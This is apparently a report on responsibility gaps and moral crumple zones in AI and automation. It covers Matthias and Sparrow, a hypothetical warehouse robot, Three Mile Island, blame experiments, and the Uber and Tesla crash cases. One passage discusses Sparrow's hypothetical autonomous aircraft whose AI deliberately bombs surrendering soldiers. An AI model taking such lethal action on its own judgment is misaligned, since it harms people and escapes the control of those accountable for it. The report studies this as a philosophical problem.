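The driving system was the most direct cause, but nobody could sensibly blame it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the legal process relied on too narrow an idea of control, under which the operator was in control because the car would have responded to her. They also partly blame Uber for testing unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona's authorities for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies. The case against Uber is stronger. The case against Arizona has to rest on how little it did to check the companies, since wanting to attract them is not a fault in itself.

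### Matthias's argument

Several parties were to blame for the crash in Tempe, but some philosophers think that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody deserves blame.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how responsibility is usually divided between manufacturers and users. A manufacturer tells users how its product will behave, which gives them control over it. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is to blame and society bears the cost, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

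Matthias argues that learning machines will make such cases common:

1. It is just to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. It is therefore unjust to blame anyone for what such a machine does.

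One of his examples is a group of lifts in a tall office building. The lifts use reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the results, to learn where people are likely to be waiting. They have to keep learning because traffic changes, for example when one floor hosts a week-long conference. Learning this way involves mistakes, so the system can still make bad decisions along the way even if there is a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach a minimum. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them.

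Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle complex tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis. He therefore expects the gap to widen until society finds a way to deal with it in moral practice and law.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft whose AI correctly identifies soldiers who have laid down their weapons and deliberately bombs them. The AI may have calculated that guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

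He thinks the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices they could not predict, and blaming them for those would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

Sparrow considers it unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible for the weapon's choice of target if the weapon really chooses for itself. An artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target, but that officer picks the target. Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible, because blame requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

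Sparrow then adds the moral premise that, in war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death. Without this, he argues, armies treat their enemies like vermin, and nobody can prosecute war crimes. Matthias asks society to deal with the gap, but Sparrow concludes that armies must not create it.

However, he accepts that the comparison with artillery may be close enough if a weapon is merely unpredictable, and he puts the autonomous weapons of 2007 in that group. His argument therefore applies only to a machine that controls its own choices so fully that the commander is not responsible for them, but that cannot be responsible either. He compares it to a child soldier, who makes decisions that no adult controls but is too young to answer for them. This comparison also weakens his argument, since most people would blame the killings on the commander who armed the child, precisely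 because he gave lethal decisions to someone who could not be responsible for them.

### Blame for taking a risk

Matthias is right that blame requires knowledge and control, but people can have enough of both without foreseeing the particular event. A drunk driver who hits someone is to blame because he knew what kind of harm drunk driving causes and could have taken a taxi, even though he did not know whom he would hit or whether he would hit anyone. Porter and colleagues add that ignorance is no excuse for someone who took too little care to find out.

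The maker of the lifts could have foreseen that lifts that learn by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting far too long, even though it could not have foreseen that this executive would miss this meeting. It could also have added a fixed rule that overrides the learned program and sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias also imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then injures a small child. Nobody programmed the gallop, but a firm that sells moving toys to families can expect collisions and limit the toy's speed.

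Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. In another footnote he rejects statistical prediction as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost optimally does not rule out errors.

But blame for taking a risk does not depend on such a guarantee. Suppose a company runs 200 robots that each make 500 trips a day, and one trip in a million injures someone. At 100,000 trips a day, the company can expect an injury about every ten days, or about 36 a year. The manager cannot say which robot will cause the next injury, but she knows enough to deserve blame if she could cheaply prevent most of the injuries and does not.

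Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable for civilian deaths. They say the same of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure that developers are culpable, because developers have less power over whether a system is deployed. That reservation is fair for an employed programmer, but not for a firm that decides whether to sell the product.

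A defender of Matthias could say that this only establishes blame for running the risk, not for the injury itself. Two managers may run the same risk, and it may lead to an injury in only one case. But the same is true of two drunk drivers, so if there is a responsibility gap here, learning machines did not create it.

### How learning weakens control

A machine's ability to learn still makes a difference, because it reduces what people can find out about the machine before they deploy it. According to Porter and colleagues, designers have less control over what such a system becomes able to do and less understanding of how it reaches its decisions.

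Aviation and car regulators usually approve the first vehicle of a type, assuming the thousandth will behave the same way. If each machine learns from its own surroundings, a test of the type no longer covers every machine. After an accident, investigators may also struggle to distinguish an error in the design from an error in what the machine learned.

The York analysis applies this to a healthcare system that gives each patient personalised advice. The system learns about the patient's condition, behaviour and preferences during use, so its designers cannot predict what it will recommend. They can stop it from recommending exercise above a certain threshold, but that limit may also rule out advice that would have helped the patient more. Porter and colleagues leave open how much control is enough. They think engineers and users share a duty to give such systems good data to learn from,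 and that a responsibility gap remains if inexplicable harm still occurs.

The clinical example also suggests which decisions people could be held responsible for. Someone has to choose the threshold, and can be asked what evidence they had that exercise below it was safe. Someone also decides whether the system keeps learning after deployment. If it stops learning, the designer can test the exact version that patients will use, and Matthias's argument is much weaker.

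So harm from a learning machine is no one's fault only if no one could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm or no one had a proportionate way to prevent it. This will sometimes happen, but much less often than Matthias's argument implies. His conclusion also doesn't extend to the law as easily as he suggests. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a civil court can order a manufacturer to pay without finding it at fault.

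### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is really four connected problems:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. This is the gap Matthias described.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their decisions to each other. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis that relied on an opaque system.
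- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in American states' welfare systems.
- In an active responsibility gap, people are not aware enough, able enough or motivated enough to prevent harm in the first place. A manager may sincerely believe that a product's side effects are not her concern, or a soldier may know the law but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully.

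A culpability gap matters partly because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful. Victims may also go without compensation. The philosopher John Danaher has warned that people who want someone to punish may look for a scapegoat.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Software that makes its calculations visible may help the doctor explain her diagnosis. But if experts need months to reconstruct why a machine failed, their explanation does not show that anyone could have foreseen the failure. A compensation scheme pays victims without establishing who should have prevented the harm, and a rich company may treat the payments as just a cost. The semantic and liability gaps that Burton and colleagues describe come from engineering and law, and belong with the engineers' analyses.

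The active responsibility gap differs from the other three because it can make someone blameworthy. If a manager never considered who might get hurt, that failure may be what she did wrong. "Gap" is a slightly misleading word for this, since she still had a duty and neglected it.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that complex technology makes this problem worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count the problem as a source of culpability gaps, but it is useful to distinguish the two.

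An investigator who had every record and honest answers from everyone could distinguish a problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap. If she found that several people were at fault, it would be a problem of many hands, in which responsibility existed all along but was spread out or hidden. If she found that everyone took reasonable care, nobody would be to blame, and there would be a true gap if it still seemed that someone should be. More evidence solves or at least reduces a problem of many hands, but only confirms a true gap.

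In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on teams of people and drone swarms, Longo (2026) describes how each party can pass responsibility to others. Designers say they built only an early framework, and data scientists say they chose the best metrics. Quality assurance staff say the system met its requirements, managers say they relied on experts, and operators say the system acted autonomously. Longo calls the result a responsibility gap.

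The conclusion that nobody is responsible follows only if every excuse is good, and some probably aren't. If the quality assurance staff knew that the requirements ignored children, for instance, they can't excuse themselves by saying that the system met the requirements. Everyone may also have done their own work defensibly while nobody was assigned to check the whole system. The fault then lies with whoever divided up the work, or with several firms that each assumed another was checking.

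### A robot updated overnight

Suppose a warehouse uses wheeled robots to carry shelves. The developer updates the robots' software overnight. An integrator, the firm that installed the robots, has set their maps and speed limits. One morning a worker kneels in an aisle to pick up a box, and a robot runs into her and breaks her arm.

The update contained a driving policy learned from records of many warehouses. In quiet aisles the robots now travel at 2 metres per second instead of 1.5, which is still within the integrator's limit. Their sensors detect a standing person from several metres away, but a kneeling person from only 1 metre.

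A robot that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If *a* is 1.5 metres per second squared, the distance is 0.75 metres at the old speed and 1.33 metres at the new one. Before the update, the robot would have stopped 25 centimetres short of the worker, but with the update it was still moving at 1 metre per second when it reached her.

Everyone had followed their own procedure:

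| Party | What they did | What the procedure left out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tested the update with people standing and walking | People kneeling |
| Integrator | Rechecked the site after changes to layout or hardware | Changes to software |
| Site manager | Read the release notes, in which the developer promised "more efficient routes" | Asking about speed, or trying the update on one robot first |
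| Operator | Tested the lights and the emergency stop before the shift | Nothing she could reasonably have been expected to add |

Following a procedure is a good excuse only if the procedure was reasonable, or if the person had no say in it and no reason to doubt it. The operator has that excuse. The site manager may have it too, if his employer did not give him the time and authority to hold back an update.

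The developer deserves the largest share of the blame. People kneel in warehouses every day, a test with a kneeling dummy would have cost little, and only the developer could have known that the robots had become faster. The firm chose to let software set the speed, even though nobody there chose the new speed itself. The integrator is also at fault, because it knew that the robots received updates but had no plan for checking those updates. This is therefore a problem of many hands rather than a culpability gap.

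A moral accountability gap remains for now. The injured worker will ask the site manager first, but he does not know why the robot failed to stop. The developer can tell her about the robot's speed and sensors, though perhaps not why the learned policy treated that aisle as quiet. Even without understanding how the policy works internally, the developer can explain why its staff thought the update was safe, which is probably what she most wants to know. If it keeps the data secret for commercial reasons, it is choosing to leave the gap open.

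These firms are private, so there is no public accountability gap. If a government inspectorate had approved overnight updates without an on-site check, it would owe the public an explanation.

The active responsibility gap existed before the accident because nobody had the job of checking whether an updated robot was still safe in this building. The integrator, which knew the aisles, did not know what had changed in the software, and the developer did not know the aisles. The gap will remain after the inquiry because blaming both firms does not give anyone that job, and the next update may arrive within weeks.

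Suppose instead that the developer had tested with people in every likely posture, the integrator had rechecked the site, and the manager had tried the update on one robot for a week. The robot still hit the worker because of a rare combination of a newly polished floor and a reflective jacket, which nobody had reason to suspect. Nobody would be to blame, so this would be a true culpability gap. In many countries the worker could still claim compensation without proving fault, and she would still be owed an explanation.

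Such a gap should not last long, because anyone who hears about the accident can foresee a similar one. But if each robot goes on learning separately, a lesson from one may not apply to another. The York researchers' worry about individual machines matters most in this case.

### Replies to the gap argument

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts responses to responsibility gaps into those that doubt the gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that treat them as a serious problem.

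In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap, and argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. He is right that people can respond to harm in ways other than assigning blame, such as demanding reasons, requiring changes or withdrawing a machine from use. But if everyone in the warehouse had taken reasonable care, treating responsibility as flexible would not make anyone blameworthy.

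Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. By responsibility he means answerability, which is close to accountability in this report's sense. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener then lists people who might be answerable in the same way for an autonomous vehicle accident, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

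Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility, and he offers it as the best explanation of such cases without claiming to prove that it exists. The idea fits the blameless version of the warehouse accident well, because the worker could still demand answers from the developer and the integrator. It does not refute Matthias, whose argument was mainly about whether anyone deserves blame. Who bears this responsibility also depends on what counts as causing a harm. The driver plainly hit the child, but a tester who approved one part of a vehicle two years earlier is a much less obvious cause.

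Having many people answerable also creates a practical problem, since the worker might receive five short statements that each refer her to someone else. An inquiry has to sort good answers from bad ones. Longo, drawing on work by the philosopher Maureen Sie, suggests distinguishing people who were overloaded or not competent, people who culpably broke a norm, and people who reasonably disagreed about what the norm should be. The last group is easy to overlook. An integrator that had openly argued that small software updates needed no site check would deserve a different response from one that skipped a check it knew was necessary.

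Other philosophers, including Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, accept some gaps. In an argument that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, they note that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this, and Simpson and Müller would tolerate it with robots as long as the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have largely settled what counts as reasonable care for bridges, but nobody has yet done so for AI. They also object to leaving that decision to engineers, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. These objections are about who sets the standard, and they don't refute the point that some harms are nobody's fault.

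Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs someone, and delegating such a choice to a machine could spare them part of a heavy burden. Suppose two patients with equal claims need the only ventilator. A doctor who lets a machine decide may feel less distress, and neither patient is treated less fairly. However, someone still has to choose the rule the machine follows, so part of the burden moves to that person. The argument also does not apply to the warehouse firms, because they could have tested with a kneeling dummy without wronging anyone.

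Champagne and Tonkens propose a third approach in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what autonomous robots do. Anyone who wanted the prestige of the office would have to accept that risk. Consent partly answers Sparrow's worry about punishing an officer unfairly, because the officer could have declined.

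A promise can make someone accountable and a contract can make them liable, but neither can make them blameworthy for something they could not have foreseen. If the general knows little about the weapon, she may deserve blame for signing carelessly. If she knows its risks well and accepts them for a good reason, she can explain that reason to the families of the dead, which partly meets Sparrow's requirement of respect for the enemy.

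The arrangement helps most when the person who signs for an update can also refuse it. In the warehouse, the developer's head of safety could accept responsibility for each update and block the ones she doubted. If the site manager signed instead, without the data to judge an update or the power to stop it, he would become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the developer's decisions.

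## Why blame falls on the nearest operator

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated or autonomous system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her version, the human operator protects the technology. The operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", while the system and its builders keep their reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

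Her definition of a moral crumple zone includes a judgement that the blame is misplaced, so it excludes an operator who had full control and caused the harm, however harshly the newspapers treat him.

A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. It usually forms when somebody else, such as a designer or a manager, does meet them, but people blame the operator instead. The two can occur together when everyone took reasonable care but the public still wants someone to punish. The operator may then get blame that nobody deserves.

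### Three Mile Island

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Water flowing past the reactor's core carries away heat, which a second circuit of water turns into steam to drive a turbine. If the water stops circulating, the core can melt. On Elish's account, the accident went as follows:

1. At 4 a.m., two maintenance workers who were trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the second circuit.
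2. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as the designers had planned.
3. Water from the backup pumps could not get through, because a worker had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.
4. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away.
5. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started.

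The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

The operators did not know about the fourth step, which makes the fifth look foolish to anyone who does. The automatic system received information about the cooling water level, but the control room did not display it, so the operators had to infer the level from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout the accident. They also faced many visual and audible alarms at once, and they mistook the readings caused by the open valve for an effect of the problem, when the valve was its source.

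Other people, who had much more time to think, had also made decisions that contributed to the accident. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but the plant's managers chose not to shut down the reactor to fix it. They had also told workers to test valves and record the tests in a way that saved time and money. An official at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought valve maintenance was under-regulated across the industry.

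The press concentrated on the operators. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it "primarily" to human error. Two months later, an Associated Press story on the regulator's report began with the operators, who had unintentionally made a small accident much worse because they did not understand the state of the reactor. The story mentioned only in its closing lines that control rooms are often badly designed and make an abnormal event hard to follow.

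The presidential commission that investigated the accident was more careful, but it helped spread the same story. Its report described systemic problems and a dangerous "mindset" at the plant, and recommended more attention to how people and computers interact. Yet it also stated early on that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. That phrase could cover everyone who contributed, including managers and regulators, but a reader who had already seen the headlines would probably think only of the people in the control room.

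Twenty years later, the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. He added that the designers had thought of everything except what would happen if the operators did intervene. That was a serious omission, because the operators were there to intervene.

Elish does not deny that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she argues that looking at those actions in isolation hides the designers, managers and regulators who shaped them. Her evidence supports this for the coverage she quotes, but a few headlines and a documentary cannot show how most people divided the blame or what happened to the operators afterwards. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France 447, who also acted on misleading information from a machine.

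Timing is probably part of the explanation. The operator's action comes last, so it is easy to picture and name. Reporters also need a cause long before investigators have traced a closed valve to a manager's instructions. Elish cites Diane Vaughan's argument, from her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle accident, that early coverage shapes how people later assign responsibility.

### How people divide blame between a person and an AI

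People may also lean toward blaming the human when they have read no coverage. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 1,801 online participants. Each participant read about a two-member team processing loan applications at a bank. One member was always human, and the other was either a second employee or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but the text did not say which member had caused it.

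Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to the human. In some versions they imagined being that human, and in others they judged someone else.

| Experiment | Participants | Whom they judged | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
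| 2, serious error | 602 in both versions | Someone else | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2, filing error | | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In all six comparisons, the human got a larger share of the responsibility with an AI partner. The differences ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is small to fairly large by the usual conventions of psychology. The experiments cover both blame by observers and the responsibility that people say they would accept themselves. The seriousness of the error made little difference.

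Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI was less free to choose than a human colleague would be, so they saw the person as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the effect. Because the researchers measured perceived autonomy rather than varying it, they cannot rule out that people first blamed the human and then judged the human to be freer.

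A bigger problem with using these results as evidence of moral crumple zones is that the slider offered only the two teammates. Participants who blamed the bank for its procedures, or the vendor for its software, had no way to say so. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer because the text gave no reason to blame either member more. That would be right for two employees, but an AI cannot deserve blame, so if responsibility has to go to one of the two, the human is the only candidate. On that view, it is odd that participants gave the AI so much responsibility, including slightly more than half in the first experiment.

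The experiments therefore show that replacing a colleague with an AI moves blame toward the person who remains, but not that this person gets blame that belongs to a company, which is what Elish describes. They also used one kind of task and imaginary errors, and the researchers did not preregister them by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand.

### How responsible operators feel

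For *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 online participants oversee a self-flying delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose its next action from a list of six. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the actions.

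In the last video, the drone crashed regardless of what participants chose. They then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the drone than those with two, four or six, and responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups. Limiting participants to one action also produced the best decisions in the earlier videos, because the AI always left the correct action available. Limiting them to two or four did not measurably improve decisions.

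The study measured only what operators felt, not whether others would blame them. It also asked them about the AI system and its developer. Ratings of the developer did not change between groups. According to the paper's summary, ratings of the AI did not change either, but the results report a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. As in the loan experiments, participants could not assign responsibility to the organisation that had put them in the operator role.

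Participants with six options felt more responsible for the final crash than those with one, although nobody could have prevented it. This was a reasonable mistake, because they did not know that every option would fail and some options looked plausible. But it means that an operator's sense of responsibility can depend on how many options the screen offers rather than on the power to prevent harm. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to provide pseudo-choices, which make the operator look responsible without making oversight effective.

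Together, the two studies suggest that an operator who can only press "approve" may feel that the machine made the decision, while observers see a person who could have refused. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if observers learned how constrained the operator was, but nobody has tested this yet.

### The prosecution in Tempe

Elish's article begins with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe while the operator was streaming a programme on her phone. The operator faced possible charges when Elish wrote the article. Prosecutors later charged her but never the company.

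Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. The county attorney of Yavapai County took the criminal case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. In March 2019 she announced that she found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no detailed explanation, and asked for more analysis of what the operator could have seen. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

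Without a public explanation, more than one reading is possible, but the case against the operator was clearly easier to make. It concerned one person's conduct on one evening, and prosecutors had video of her looking down and data from the streaming service. To convict the company, they would probably have had to show that people senior enough to represent it had disregarded a serious risk. Uber's failures were spread among the engineers who delayed the braking, the managers who removed the second operator, and whoever should have reviewed the recordings. Each could point to a safeguard that someone else was supposed to provide, and the operator was the last safeguard.

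Criminal law also cannot find an operator partly guilty of a death. A court either convicts a defendant or does not, and it considers only those whom a prosecutor charges. Herzberg's family could seek damages from Uber, but they settled, so no jury compared the company's conduct with the operator's.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Florida did make such a comparison in August 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which the two sides agreed on before the trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. Autopilot was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph.

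He then dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes.

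McGee settled with the victims' side, which left Tesla as the defendant. Before the trial, Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and that a distracted driver had caused it. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla has regularly blamed drivers in such cases. This defense had succeeded in an earlier trial in which the driver was a plaintiff and had been drinking. In Benavides, for the first time, the victim was a third party, so the jury could not reject her family's claim on the ground that she had been careless.

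The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three safeguards, which the US Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists while arguing against them:

- a restriction that would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

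They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's 33% share came to $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's share was about $86 million, which Tesla does not have to pay. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) reports the full award of $329 million, which includes McGee's share.

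The two parts of what Tesla owes have different implications for blame. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm and policy centre that supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the plaintiffs relied entirely on strict liability at trial. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product without having done anything wrong, so the 33% is not in itself a finding of moral fault. For punitive damages, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jury condemned Tesla's conduct by awarding them, although it did not have to say which conduct it meant.

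Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, that the car was not defective, and that the company had given extensive warnings. According to Fortune (2025), it also complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up its chief executive, Elon Musk. Bloom rejected the request in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she said that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

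Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Its supporters make two main arguments about liability. The US Chamber of Commerce says that the three safeguards were not standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and that Florida law judges a product by what was possible when the firm made it. It also says that added safeguards can create new risks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake needlessly and be hit from behind.

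The Washington Legal Foundation argues that a company should not have to pay punitive damages if it followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse, and was less to blame than someone else. Both organisations warn that the verdict will discourage firms from developing safety features.

The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about the safety of Autopilot and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers the argument about innovation by saying that liability gives firms a reason to make better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

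The court could also leave Tesla liable and reduce the punitive damages:

| Outcome | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
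| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | none | $42.6 million |
| Tesla not liable | none | none | nothing |

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would help Tesla only if the court multiplied Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, as Tesla wants, because three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

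On 9 November 2026, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash. The appeal was still undecided on that date.

### When the operator really is negligent

The most serious objection to Elish's concept is that some operators really are negligent. Both drivers let a phone distract them from the road. If every operator of a complex system can claim to be a moral crumple zone, people with dangerous jobs have less reason to be careful. It is also a little insulting to treat a trained adult as a component that could not have acted differently.

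Elish can reply that her definition excludes people who had enough control and deserve the blame they get. But the definition does not say how to identify them. Three questions can help, provided that investigators answer them from the operator's position at the time:

1. What did the operator know about the danger and about the machine's limits?
2. What could the operator have done to prevent the harm, with the time and controls available?
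3. What did the designer or deployer ask the operator to do, and can an ordinary trained person do it for as long as the job lasts?

Operators deserve blame if they knew enough to see the danger, could have prevented the harm, and failed at something people can reasonably do. If any of these conditions is missing through no earlier fault of their own, blaming them for the harm creates a moral crumple zone. The control room operators at Three Mile Island did not meet the first condition. They could have left the pumps running, but they had reason to turn them off because of their instrument readings.

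The two drivers were in a different position:

| | Operator in Tempe | McGee |
|---|---|---|
| Knew | Uber banned phones, and pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks | The car would not stop for signs, and he was responsible for driving safely |
| Could do | Take control at once, with 2 to 4 seconds to respond if attentive | Brake, with a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet |
| Was asked to do | Watch the road alone for long periods in which little happened | Supervise a car that steered itself, on a road for which its manual did not recommend Autosteer |

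The operator in Tempe meets the first two conditions. Whether she meets the third depends on which failure people blame her for. Nobody can watch an uneventful road indefinitely, so if her mind had wandered in the thirty-ninth minute, most of the blame would belong to the company that relied on her attention. But she could have left the programme off, so it was fair to hold her responsible for choosing to watch it. It was still unfair that she alone faced a criminal court for a death that Uber's managers had also made more likely, and in that respect she did take blame for the company.

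McGee also deserves blame. At 62 mph a car takes 11 seconds to travel 1,000 feet, so he had time to stop. His foot was on the accelerator, and just over a minute before the crash the dashboard had warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. He admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

McGee's beliefs about the car are a partial excuse. He knew it was not self-driving, but he thought it would stop for a parked car. He probably watched videos of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel. There is no evidence that he saw Tesla's video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, or heard Musk's 2017 statement that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that he was confused about Autopilot, but conceded that she had no empirical data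 showing that the name confused drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 7% of drivers (47 of 675) thought the car could drive itself.

None of this settles how much blame the companies deserve. Participants in the loan experiments could give one teammate more responsibility only by giving the other less, and a jury's percentages must add up to 100, but one person's moral guilt need not reduce another's. The same three questions therefore apply to Tesla, and the answers depend on how far back one looks. Before the trial, the plaintiffs and Tesla agreed that McGee was better placed than the company to prevent the crash in the last five seconds.

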